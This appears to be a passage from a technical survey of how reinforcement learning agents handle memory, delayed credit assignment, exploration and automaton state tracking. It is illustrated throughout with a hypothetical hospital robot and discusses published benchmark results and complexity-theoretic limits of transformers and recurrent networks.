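Transformers improved memory far more than credit assignment. Adding layers helped them in the Active T-Maze up to a length of about 100 and in Key-to-Door up to about 120, but not beyond. Four layers did no better than two. In simulated control tasks that needed only short memory, the transformers usually learned more slowly than the LSTMs.

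Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment caused the failures in the Active T-Maze. The transformers had already shown that they could remember the cue, and their returns above zero showed that they reached the junction. Two details of the training complicate this conclusion.

Their agents used a discount factor of 0.99. Visiting the oracle raises the expected final reward by 0.5, but discounting this gain back to the first step reduces it to about 0.04 at length 250 and 0.003 at length 500. A discount factor closer to 1 would have given the first step a stronger signal. In the Passive T-Maze, discounting hardly affects the decisive turn because it comes immediately before the reward.

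The agents also explored very little after early training. Their chance of a random action fell to 1/T per step, split among four actions. At length 250, an agent that had settled on going right would start by going left in only about one episode in a thousand. An agent that reached the junction may still have seen the oracle too rarely to learn from it.

### Tests since 2023

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, found that a different memory could succeed where transformers had failed. Their memory is a matrix M with the update

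Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ⊙ Cₜ + Uₜ,

where U adds new content and C, which depends on the current input, rescales each old entry by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor near 0 erases an entry, and a factor above 1 strengthens it. A random choice among 128 sets of parameters at each step keeps long products of these factors from shrinking or growing too fast, which helps gradients survive over many steps.

On Visual Match, this agent reached 100 percent success with both 250 and 500 steps of apple collecting, while the next best memory design reached 77 and 25 percent, respectively. On Key-to-Door, it achieved high success at both lengths, while agents with every other memory design, including a GRU and GPT-2, learned nothing useful. These results come from three runs per design.

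The Key-to-Door result is surprising because the policy hardly needs memory. There is only one door, and the agent should go there with or without the key. But the value estimate needs memory, because the agent is rewarded at the door only if it picked up the key hundreds of steps earlier. If the network's memory doesn't retain the pickup, the network assigns the same value with or without the key and cannot credit the pickup for the reward. Better memory can therefore improve credit assignment even when the policy needs little memory. By the same reasoning, the automaton state may help the hospital robot learn which early actions matter, although the task's credit assignment length stays at 40.

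Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sliding Windows*, distinguish how far back an agent must look from how much it must store. Their agent has a fixed number of slots for observations and learns which observation to discard at each step. Two slots are enough for either T-Maze, one for the cue and one for the current observation. After training in a Passive T-Maze of length 16, the agent solved one of length 1,000,000 every time. Agents that kept only the last 16 observations, enough for training, failed at the new length. The test measures how long a learned memory lasts, not whether an agent can learn from a reward a million steps away.

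Recurrent memories have also done better in some later T-Mazes. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, every memory design solved the T-Maze in every run. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents in mazes with a series of corridors, where they must repeatedly replace an old cue with a new one. An LSTM trained with PPO succeeded in most of these tasks, and after training on corridors of length up to 5, it had partial success in corridors of length 10. The hospital robot's memory must handle the same kind of replacement, but these corridors are short.

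Direct access to old records still seems to help on longer tasks. *Memo* (2025) compared a transformer that attends to all its past summaries with a recurrent version in a T-Maze of length 2,000. The recurrent version never kept a perfect average reward for three checkpoints in a row. *Memo* attributes this to the long path that gradients must take through the recurrent summaries.

Delayed rewards also cause problems for language models that act as agents, even though these can usually reread much of their own transcript. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) reports that the policy-gradient method REINFORCE++ scored 0.175 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, then fell to 0.035 as training continued. It attributes the drop to noisy gradients over hundreds of tokens. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that rewards for final outcomes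 teach a simplified transformer chains of steps up to a critical length, beyond which the gradient becomes almost flat. Supervising the intermediate steps overcomes this barrier.

### When the agent never finds the reward

Neither memory nor credit assignment helps an agent that never encounters a reward. Suppose the station and the ward are at opposite ends of a corridor, 30 steps apart. A robot that starts at the station and moves left or right at random takes 900 steps on average to reach the ward. If episodes last 100 steps, it would deliver in fewer than one episode in a hundred.

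*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* studies this third cause of failure by adding exploration bonuses to agents that each have one of five kinds of memory, and to one agent with none. One bonus, E3B, rewards observations unlike those already seen in the episode. The other, NovelD, mainly rewards first visits to unfamiliar places.

The study uses three tasks. In the first, the agent must discover an invisible path by trial and error and remember it, because each false step sends it back to the start. The second is a version of MiniGrid-Memory, a maze that Ni and colleagues say has the same structure as the Active T-Maze. The agent sees only a small area around itself, so it must find a cue and remember it until it reaches a junction. In the third, a fixed display shows ten symbols, and the agent must repeat them in reverse order. The table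 gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs, without a bonus and with E3B.

| Memory | Hidden path | With E3B | Distant cue | With E3B | Reverse recall | With E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 | 18 | 50 | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| LSTM | 14 | 17 | 50 | 98 | 91 | 93 |
| RetNet | 16 | 56 | 49 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 63 | 76 | 97 | 33 | 31 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 34 | 86 | 76 | 1 | 1 |
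| none | 6 | 0 | 35 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the distant-cue task, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents did no better than chance until they received the bonus. Their networks could hold the cue, so lack of memory was not the obstacle. A wider view, which makes the cue easy to see, also raised their success rate to between 67 and 76 percent without the bonus.

These results strengthen the doubt about the Active T-Maze, but they do not completely separate exploration from credit assignment. The bonus brings the agent to the cue more often and rewards the visit immediately instead of at the end of the episode.

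The hidden path task requires both exploration and a capable memory. On this task, the E3B exploration bonus greatly helped RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, hardly helped the GRU and LSTM, and made the agent without memory perform worse. In reverse recall, the agent sees the same symbols whatever it does, so exploring has no benefit and the bonus made almost no difference.

The study also found that small penalties can stop exploration. When each step off the hidden path carried a penalty of 1/128, every agent without a bonus had a final success rate of zero. The penalty didn't change the optimal policy, because a perfect agent would never leave the path. But the agents learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. Either bonus restored the success of agents with the better memories, even though NovelD's bonus per step was less than a third of the penalty. A designer who penalizes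 the hospital robot for every contact with a contaminated object could see the same effect.

As in the cookie study, a reward machine can reproduce the reward without supplying the missing memory. One state is enough to reproduce the reward for the hidden path, because the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal by any route. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised RetNet without a bonus from 16 to 75 percent. With equally frequent rewards for re-entering known tiles, every agent with memory stayed at 7 percent or less.

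### Shaping and the 40 steps

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for progress before it receives the final reward. The sign of the potential determines whether shaping shortens the robot's credit assignment length. The following calculation applies the definition to the robot's route. It is not a published result, so it shows each step for readers to check.

Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(state after n steps) − Φ(current state). Two actions available in the same state share the last term, so it cancels when we compare them. If ΔGₙ is the difference between their ordinary n-step rewards and ΔΦ is the difference between the potentials they lead to after n steps, the shaped difference is

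ΔGₙ + γⁿΔΦ.

With γ = 0.9, value iteration on the machine gave v\* = 0.9 for contaminated, 1 for clean and 0 for the terminal states. The table compares a robot that sets off at once with one that waits one step first. A positive number means that setting off at once is better.

| Steps counted (n) | No shaping | Φ = +v\* | Φ = −v\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.035 | −0.035 |
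| 11 to 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

After 10 steps, the first robot is clean and the second is still contaminated. With Φ = +v\*, the shaped difference is 0.9¹⁰ × (1 − 0.9), or about 0.035, so the better action already looks better. The credit assignment length at the start falls from 40 to 10. Once the robot leaves the station, its potential does not change until it reaches the ward, so the length there is 30, the longest on the route.

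With Φ = −v\*, the potential that Toro Icarte and colleagues published, setting off at once looks worse after 10 steps and looks better only at the delivery on step 40, so the longest stretch remains 40 steps. Other work uses the opposite sign. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* sets the potential equal to the machine state's value, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives higher potentials to machine states closer to the goal.

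A shorter credit assignment length does not guarantee faster learning. The definition considers only which action looks better, not by how much, and Ni and colleagues note that it ignores random variation in intermediate rewards. The starting Q-values also affect learning speed, since reward shaping has the same effect on a tabular learner as changing them.

Adding automaton states can shorten the stretch further. If every route from the station to the ward passes a lift halfway, the designer can make passing the lift a required stage of the machine. With Φ = +v\*, the longest stretch then falls to 15 steps. Setting the potential to the optimal value of each pair (s, u) would reduce it to 1 step, but computing those values amounts to solving the task.

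### Moving the reward to the action that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shortens the delay between actions and their rewards without an automaton. It trains an LSTM on completed episodes to predict the final return from each partial episode. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward.

Suppose the LSTM predicts a 10 percent chance of delivery at the start, 30 percent once the robot has passed the station, and 100 percent when it enters the ward clean. The station step receives a reward of 0.2 and the ward step 0.7. The remaining 0.1 goes to the start of the episode, so the total is still 1. The robot now earns a reward immediately when it passes the station, because the LSTM has learned that doing so makes delivery more likely.

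Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this method return redistribution and prove that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as each episode keeps its original total return. If the redistribution is perfect, no action changes the expected sum of later rewards, so the learner can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, leaves the original delayed reward in place. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that *RUDDER* learned exponentially faster on artificial tasks with delayed rewards than reward shaping, Monte Carlo tree search (which plans by simulating possible futures) and TD(λ) (which passes each update back over many earlier steps). It also improved scores on Atari games, especially those with delayed rewards.

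*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains that *RUDDER* disables the LSTM's forget and output gates and trains the network to predict the return at every step as well as at the end. The redistributed rewards add up to the LSTM's final prediction, which only approximates the true return, so the guarantee requires a correction for the remaining error.

The LSTM in *RUDDER* needs some successful episodes to learn from, so it does not solve the exploration problem. It also changes only the rewards, so the hospital robot's policy would still need the automaton state or a memory of its own to behave differently before and after the station.

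Temporal Value Transport, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses attention for a similar purpose. When the agent retrieves an early memory at a later step, the method adds the later step's estimated value to the reward of the remembered step. If the robot retrieves its memory of visiting the station while standing at the ward door, the visit receives credit immediately, no matter how many steps separate the two. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that this can change which policies are optimal and does not remove all the delayed reward.

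Later methods mostly score intermediate steps in other ways. *TAMTRL* (2026) lists several for language models, including a second model that judges each step, repeated simulations from intermediate points, and counterfactual estimates of what a step contributed. According to the paper, most are complex or rely on an outside model, which increases the resources needed for training. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* keeps the idea behind *RUDDER* but weights credit by memory retrieval.

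## How reliably do neural networks track an automaton's state?

State tracking means correctly computing the automaton's current state from a sequence of events. The hospital robot's automaton does this with a table lookup, so its state is always right as long as the events it receives are correct. A network with learned memory must reproduce that table with trained weights. It may work on short episodes but fail on long ones, or fail on only a few histories. Many experiments leave out the robot and the rewards so researchers can compare the network's outputs directly with the automaton's states.

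### The robot's requirement is a flip-flop

A flip-flop is an automaton that stores one bit. It has two states, 0 and 1, and three inputs, which write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing:

δ(q, write 0) = 0, δ(q, write 1) = 1, δ(q, nothing) = q.

Event c sets the robot's memory bit to "contaminated", event d sets it to "clean", and a step with no event leaves it unchanged. Event w reads the bit. Nothing else the robot encounters should change it.

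Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that any finite automaton can be built from flip-flops, which store one bit each, and machines whose inputs only permute their states. An automaton with no permuting part needs only flip-flops, in a fixed number of layers. A network that cannot reliably store one bit is therefore a poor candidate for running a larger reward machine.

### Rare errors in transformers

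In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested networks on this task alone. Each 512-symbol training string consisted of 256 pairs, each an instruction (write, read or ignore) followed by a bit. The bit after a read had to match the bit after the latest write. About 80 percent of the instructions were ignores, and the rest were split evenly between reads and writes. The main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and trained on about 82 million symbols.

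On new strings of the same kind, almost every transformer answered all 26,508 reads correctly. Liu and colleagues then tested strings that were possible but rare in training. In the sparse set, 98 percent of instructions were "ignore", so the latest write was often a hundred or more pairs before the read. In the dense set, only 10 percent were "ignore", and there were many outdated writes near the latest one. The transformers still answered most sparse reads correctly, but they made scattered errors on both sets. The error rate varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed, and between successive checkpoints of one training run.

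An LSTM with 133,000 parameters and one twentieth of the training made no errors on either set, in 100 out of 100 runs.

A two-layer transformer can represent the correct solution, so the errors come from the learned weights. Liu and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer on a string of 834 symbols with only two writes. Early in the string, it correctly attended to the latest write. Towards the end, its attention had shifted almost entirely to recent reads, which were of no use. The hand-set attention weights described earlier fail in a similar way over long gaps.

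They trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no detected error. More data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks helped far less, and sometimes reduced errors on sparse strings while increasing them on dense ones. Randomly zeroing half of the input embedding during training reduced errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold, and penalising attention for spreading over many positions reduced errors about tenfold. However, no remedy eliminated the errors without sparse and dense strings added to the training data.

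For a robot, the best remedy requires knowing in advance which histories will be rare. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also produces its own training data, so once the robot has learned to go quickly from the station to the ward, it seldom experiences a long stretch with few events. A blocked corridor could later cause such a stretch, for which the robot would have had little training.

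### How small error rates add up

If a network reports the wrong state with independent probability p at each step, the chance of at least one error in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

With an error probability of p = 1/10,000 per step, the chance of at least one error in T = 10,000 steps is 63 percent. A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To bring the chance of an error over that period below 1 percent, p would have to be about one in a million.

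Ordinary tests are too short to detect such rates. A network that errs once in 10,000 reads has a 7 percent chance of completing a test of 26,508 reads without a mistake. If a network makes no mistakes on that test, and the reads are independent, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate is below about 1 in 8,800. The sparse set, with 353,875 reads, lowers that bound to about 1 in 118,000 for an LSTM that made no errors.

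Treating errors as independent is a simplification. The transformers' errors depended strongly on the type of string, so a robot could work for weeks without an error and then make several on one unusual day. The consequences of an error also depend on the automaton. If a recurrent network stores the wrong bit for the hospital robot, the next c or d overwrites it, but some other automata have no event that corrects an earlier mistake.

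The automaton's lookup adds no errors of its own, although a wrong event detection can put it in the wrong state too.

### Parity and permutations

Suppose the ward door has a button that switches it between locked and unlocked. The door's state depends on whether the number of presses so far is even or odd, a property called parity. The automaton has two states, like the flip-flop, but looking up the latest press is no longer enough. Because every press changes the state, one missed press leaves the answer wrong from then on.

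Suppose a storeroom has five bays, each with a trolley. Button A moves each trolley to the next bay, with the trolley in bay 5 going to bay 1. Button B cycles the trolleys in the first four bays the same way and leaves bay 5 alone. A five-state automaton can track which bay holds one sterile trolley. Combinations of the two buttons can put the five trolleys in any of their 120 orders. These rearrangements form the group S₅, which researchers use as a standard hard case for state tracking.

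To find out whether a network with a fixed number of layers can solve such problems at every length, theorists compare it with a logic circuit. Two classes of problem matter here:

- TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the problem.
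- NC¹ contains problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate has a bounded number of inputs, and the number of gates is again polynomial.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

We can track the trolleys in logarithmic depth by repeatedly combining button presses in pairs, as with the updates of a linear recurrent network. Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking S₅ is NC¹-complete, so a constant-depth method for it would give constant-depth methods for everything in NC¹. Parity is easier and lies in TC⁰, because constant-depth circuits can count using majority gates.

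Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer with O(log n) bits of precision, where n is the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer of polynomial size can track the trolleys at every input length. This limit depends on both fixed depth and limited precision. Proofs that transformers are Turing complete usually assume unlimited precision, and a transformer whose depth grows with log n can follow the pairwise method.

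*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains why a transformer's depth can limit how many state updates it can track. Each new state depends on the previous state and the new input, so its representation may have to sit one layer deeper than the last. In that case, the model eventually runs out of layers, and its shallower layers cannot use what the deeper ones have computed. Not every task needs a new layer for each update. In a flip-flop task, for example, the model can skip directly to the latest write.

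### From regular languages to reinforcement learning

*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies these limits to agents. It turns any regular language L into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step, the agent observes a random symbol and a hidden automaton for L changes state. When an end marker appears, the agent must answer "accept" or "reject", and it earns a reward of 1 if it has judged the whole string correctly. An optimal policy therefore recognises L, so an agent design that cannot recognise every regular language cannot solve every POMDP.

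Their first theorem covers episodes of limited length. Assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and that L is NC¹-complete. For any fixed depth and any polynomial, there is a length n at which no transformer agent of that depth, with log n precision and a hidden dimension below the polynomial, solves the task. Their example is the language

((0 + 1)³(01\*0 + 1))\*,

where + means "or". Its automaton has five states, on which 0 and 1 act exactly like buttons A and B. Even a small automaton can thus be hard for a transformer. The theorem does not give the length at which failure begins, so a large enough network might still handle every episode a robot will ever face.

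The second theorem drops the precision assumption and the limit on length. It applies when, for some final symbol and infinitely many lengths, L contains some but not all strings of that length ending in that symbol. It also assumes that the part of the agent that turns the transformer's output into values or action probabilities is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in its input. Under these conditions, no transformer agent can solve the task at every length.

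The proof uses Hahn's (2020) lemma that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the transformer's final output by an amount of order 1/n. The condition on L guarantees that there are pairs of strings that differ in one symbol but need opposite answers. As n grows, the agent's outputs for the two strings in such a pair become almost identical.

The hospital robot's requirement meets this condition, since some but not all histories that end in a quiet step leave the robot clean. Still, a network with sharp attention may not reach the limit until the record is very long. If attention scores can differ by at most 10, one step can receive up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of another. That step can take 98 percent of the attention in a record of 512 steps, but only 18 percent in a record of 100,000 steps and 0.2 percent in a record of 10 million.

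Lu and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the Lipschitz assumption. An agent that picks the action with the highest value needs only the sign of the difference between action values, however small that difference is. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that recognises parity this way. Lu and colleagues argue that such a network still does not reconstruct the underlying state well enough to handle longer inputs in practice.

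### What Lu and colleagues measured

The experiments paired DQN with three kinds of memory: a small GPT-style transformer, an LSTM and the linear recurrent unit (LRU), a diagonal linear recurrence. They tested the agents on three languages. A string belongs to Even Pairs if its first and last symbols match, and to Parity if it contains an even number of 1s. The third language, Sym(5), is the five-state language described above.

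All three agents could learn short versions of the tasks. As episodes grew longer, the LSTM generally did best and GPT worst. GPT solved Even Pairs, where it only had to look up the first symbol, but failed on the medium-length version of Sym(5). On Parity, GPT's hidden states reflected little more than the current symbol until the end marker appeared, when it processed the whole history. Lu and colleagues compare this to memorising the strings.

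The networks were also scored from −1 to 1 on how well their hidden states separated by true automaton state. On Sym(5), the LSTM scored 0.12, the LRU 0.05 and GPT −0.13. The recurrent networks captured more of the state than GPT did, but even 0.12 is low, and their hidden states did not form neat groups matching the automaton's nodes.

Lu and colleagues trained the agents on strings of up to 25 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 57. Averaged over five runs, the LSTM generalised best to the longer strings. The LRU did much better than GPT on Parity and Sym(5). GPT did better than the LRU on Even Pairs but failed at greater lengths.

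Enlarging GPT made little difference on Sym(5) at length 25. Lu and colleagues think this confirms their theory, but the theorem gives no specific result for length 25. In an earlier paper, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary supervised training could teach shallow transformers to combine sequences of five-element permutations. The single reward at the end of each episode may therefore have contributed to GPT's failure.

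Lu and colleagues also compared the networks on eight robot-control tasks, which are less artificial. The agents saw either positions or velocities but not both, so they had to infer the other from earlier steps. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play, the LRU averaged 88.2, the LSTM 74.6 and GPT 39.3. With full observations, the averages were 139.7, 140.3 and 135.0, so GPT's weakness came from the missing information. Lu and colleagues state that both recurrent designs beat GPT on all eight tasks, but in their reported scores the LSTM beat GPT on only five.

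GPT did much better on tasks that required the agent to remember a single cue. It was the only design to solve the longest Passive T-Maze, and both GPT and the LRU outperformed the LSTM on these tasks. Lu and colleagues place such tasks below TC⁰ and note that no existing benchmark with discrete states had turned out to be NC¹-complete. Their first theorem therefore concerns problems that benchmark designers have rarely posed, and the hospital robot's flip-flop belongs to the easiest class.

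### Replacing old information

The hospital robot must discard "clean" when it touches a contaminated object. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* tests the same ability in corridor mazes called the Endless T-Maze. The cue in each corridor indicates whether to turn left or right at the next junction.

The table gives success rates for corridors of random length, up to 10 steps, averaged over ten training runs. FFM stores traces that fade at fixed rates, and SHM is the matrix memory that solved Key-to-Door in the study by Le and colleagues. The last column shows the chance of guessing every turn correctly.

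| Corridors | PPO-LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.001 |

FFM did much better when every corridor had the same length. With ten corridors of exactly 10 steps, it succeeded in 73% of episodes and PPO-LSTM in 83%. FFM's memory fades at a fixed rate, which suits cues that arrive on a fixed schedule, while the LSTM can discard a cue whenever a new one arrives. In a further comparison, a recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few settings. A GRU did better, and the LSTM performed best on new corridor lengths.

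GTrXL's results are close to guessing in every setting, even with one corridor, where it had no old information to replace. Its context was longer than the episode, so the cue was always available. The study suggests that GTrXL trains unstably when rewards are sparse, citing its success every time on an easy task with frequent rewards. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a corridor of at most 10 steps does not delay the reward very long. Ni and colleagues had already solved much longer T-Mazes using transformers trained with DQN. The benchmark therefore shows that this transformer agent failed to learn the task, but not that transformers in general cannot replace old information.

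The LSTM's success did not extend to Color-Cubes, a grid game in which the agent must reach a cube of a given colour. The two harder modes have three cubes on a 5 by 5 grid, the target changes twice, and cubes sometimes jump to new cells. The agent sees the colours only at certain moments. In the hardest mode, it sees where the cubes are after a jump but has to work out which one moved.

Every agent scored 0.00 in both modes. Three colours can match three visible positions in six ways, and there are three possible targets, so the hidden information has only 18 possible combinations. But the agents also had to explore and navigate, and PPO-LSTM succeeded in only 52% of episodes even with a single cube, so it is unclear from the zero scores whether memory was the obstacle.

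### Which limits have newer recurrent networks lifted?

Early linear recurrent networks traded some state-tracking ability for fast training. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that S4 and Mamba, two widely used designs, are limited to TC⁰, as transformers are. Later designs remove much of this limit by changing the matrix that multiplies the hidden state at each step.

The hospital robot's flip-flop was never out of reach for Mamba. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) cites a proof that diagonal networks with input-dependent, non-negative factors can handle every star-free language. These are the languages whose automata have no permuting part. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for Gated DeltaNet, a newer linear design, when all its eigenvalues are positive. (An eigenvalue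 is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses.)

The same diagonal networks cannot compute parity at every length with finite precision. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) illustrates a simple remedy. The network stores a single number that starts at 1. Each press of the door button multiplies it by −1, and every other step multiplies it by 1, so it is 1 after an even number of presses and −1 after an odd number. This requires a negative eigenvalue and a multiplier that depends on the input. For diagonal networks, counting in threes requires complex eigenvalues, which can rotate the stored number by a third of a circle at each event.

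The trolleys need more than this. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but pressing A and then B moves the trolleys differently from pressing B and then A. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that S₅ is beyond linear networks whose matrices are diagonal or do not depend on the input, and that non-diagonal matrices can overcome the limit. A simple example is the reflection

I − vvᵀ, with v = (1, −1),

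which swaps the two entries of a vector. Any rearrangement of five trolleys takes at most four swaps, so a network that multiplies four such reflections per step can represent it. The following table summarises what each design can represent, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

| Design | Flip-flop | Parity | Five-trolley tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of fixed depth, log precision | yes | yes, if only the highest output counts | no |
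| Linear, diagonal, non-negative factors | yes | no | no |
| Linear, input-dependent reflections | yes | yes | yes |
| LSTM | yes | yes | yes |

Experiments confirm that some of these networks learn what they can represent. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) required networks to output the combined permutation after every input. A block-diagonal linear network matched the LSTM, solving every task with permutations of two to five elements. Another linear network, H-LRU, solved only the two-element task, although its eigenvalues could be negative and complex. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols, with only the final state as a label, and tested them on sequences of up to 500. The networks with its sparse transition matrices tracked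 states well at these lengths.

*Olmo Hybrid* notes that linear networks do worse than transformers on tasks that require recalling many details, because their memory is bounded. Linear updates also cannot correct small errors in the weights. If training sets the parity factor to −0.999 instead of −1, the signal falls to 37 percent of its strength after 1,000 presses and to less than 0.01 percent after 10,000. An LSTM can counter this decay by using feedback to push its memory back toward a stable value, and an automaton avoids it because it has no values between its states.

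Uncertainty makes the task even harder. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers permutations that happen only with some probability. If porters may have swapped five trolleys unseen, an exact memory needs a probability for each of the 120 possible orders. Observing which trolley is in bay 1 leaves 24 possible orders. A linear update can add weight to these orders, but the observation alone does not determine how to divide it among them.

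### Staying correct on longer sequences

A network that can represent an automaton may still learn a method that works only at the lengths it trained on. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* describes how a transformer can reproduce T steps of an automaton with only about log T layers, and sometimes with a fixed number. These shortcuts are exact, but the general construction needs more parameters as T grows. A network that has learned a shortcut for 100 steps therefore isn't guaranteed to work for 1,000.

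Recurrent networks apply the same update at every step, so what they learn from short sequences carries over to longer ones more naturally than it does in transformers. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) measured this difference. Transformers learned simple state-tracking tasks fairly efficiently when all sequences had the same length, but they needed much more data to cover several lengths, even when the test lengths also appeared in training. A robot's episodes vary in length, so a transformer trained on them would also need more data.

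Whether a transformer can represent a language is a poor predictor of how well it generalises to longer strings. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares the languages (ab + bbaa)\* and (ab + aabb)\*. Their automata look very similar, yet transformers generalise to longer strings much better on one than on the other. Earlier theories, which classify languages by whether a transformer can express them, do not explain this difference. A designer therefore cannot easily predict from a reward machine's size or shape alone whether a transformer will track its state on long episodes.

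A transformer can also write out the automaton state after every event and read it back before the next one. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track states this way. How far the skill extends to longer problems depends on the task's algebraic structure. Liu and colleagues point out that writing out each state amounts to the recurrent solution, since the network then only has to look back one step. They add that the network could still make errors if a single step contains a flip-flop.

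LSTMs can also lose accuracy on longer strings. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tested several networks on S₅ and counted a string as correct only if the network made no mistakes on it. The LSTM was correct on 99.9 percent of strings of length 40 and 85.8 percent of strings of length 1,000. If its errors were independent, these figures would correspond to about one error per 40,000 steps at length 40 and one per 6,500 at length 1,000. Its error rate per step thus rose with string length. It remained exact on smaller groups of permutations.

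Transformers with two or six layers were correct on at most 14.4 percent of strings of length 40, a length within their training range. A looped transformer, which applies the same layers once per symbol, was correct on 68.2 percent of strings at length 40 but 0.0 percent at length 1,000.

*The Lagrangian Brain* also tried a method that tracks the state without a trained network. The method listed every combination of state, symbol and next state that occurred in the training strings, and ruled out all the others. The resulting transition table was exact at every length tested. But the training strings included the correct state at each step, and a robot learning from rewards usually has no such labels.

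## What if the automaton or its event detector is missing or wrong?

An exact transition table gives the right automaton state only if it receives the right events. Suppose the hospital robot leaves the decontamination station clean and brushes against a used trolley, but the labelling function misses the contact. The automaton receives "no event" and stays in the "clean" state. The policy gets the same input as it would after a trip without any contact, so the robot enters the ward contaminated.

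The error lasts until the next write to memory. A second contact corrects the memory if the detector catches it, and another pass through the station makes the stored value "clean" true again. If the detector misses 5 percent of contacts independently, it misses two in a row only 0.25 percent of the time. But a detector that cannot recognise one kind of trolley will miss every contact with it, so repeated contact with that kind will not correct the memory.

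A learned memory may recover from a detector error sooner if it receives raw observations. If a later camera image shows a smear on the gripper, a recurrent network can revise its hidden state at that step, whereas the automaton changes state only when it receives an event. This works only if the evidence is visible and training included enough such cases. A recurrent network that receives only the detector's output has no more evidence than the automaton. A policy that receives both the automaton state and the camera image could also learn to disregard "clean" when the image shows a smear, provided it trained with the faulty detector.

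If the training reward comes from the same faulty detector, a robot that enters the ward after an undetected contact earns a reward of 1. Training then encourages contacts that the detector misses.

### Estimating the automaton state from uncertain events

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that know the reward machine but not the true labelling function. True events determine the rewards during training, but the agent has only an imperfect detector. The paper proves that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs (s, u) of environment state and automaton state. The choice of detector therefore does not change which behaviour is optimal, though a good detector can make it easier to learn.

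They compare three ways to estimate the automaton state:

- Naive takes the detector's best guess about the events and feeds it to the automaton as if it were certain.
- Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a probability b(u) for each automaton state. If the detector gives probability m(σ) to events σ, the new probability of state u is the sum of b(u′)m(σ) over all pairs with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.
- Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) predicts the probabilities of the automaton states directly from the whole history, for example with a recurrent network.

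IBU can still produce false certainty because it treats repeated guesses about the same fact as independent evidence. Suppose the decontamination station may have run out of disinfectant, and the detector gives a 50 percent chance that a pass through it works. After one pass, IBU gives the robot a 50 percent chance of being clean. After five passes, it gives 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent. But the passes either all work or all fail, depending on whether the tank is empty, so the correct figure is still 50 percent. A robot that uses IBU could learn to pass repeatedly through an empty station.

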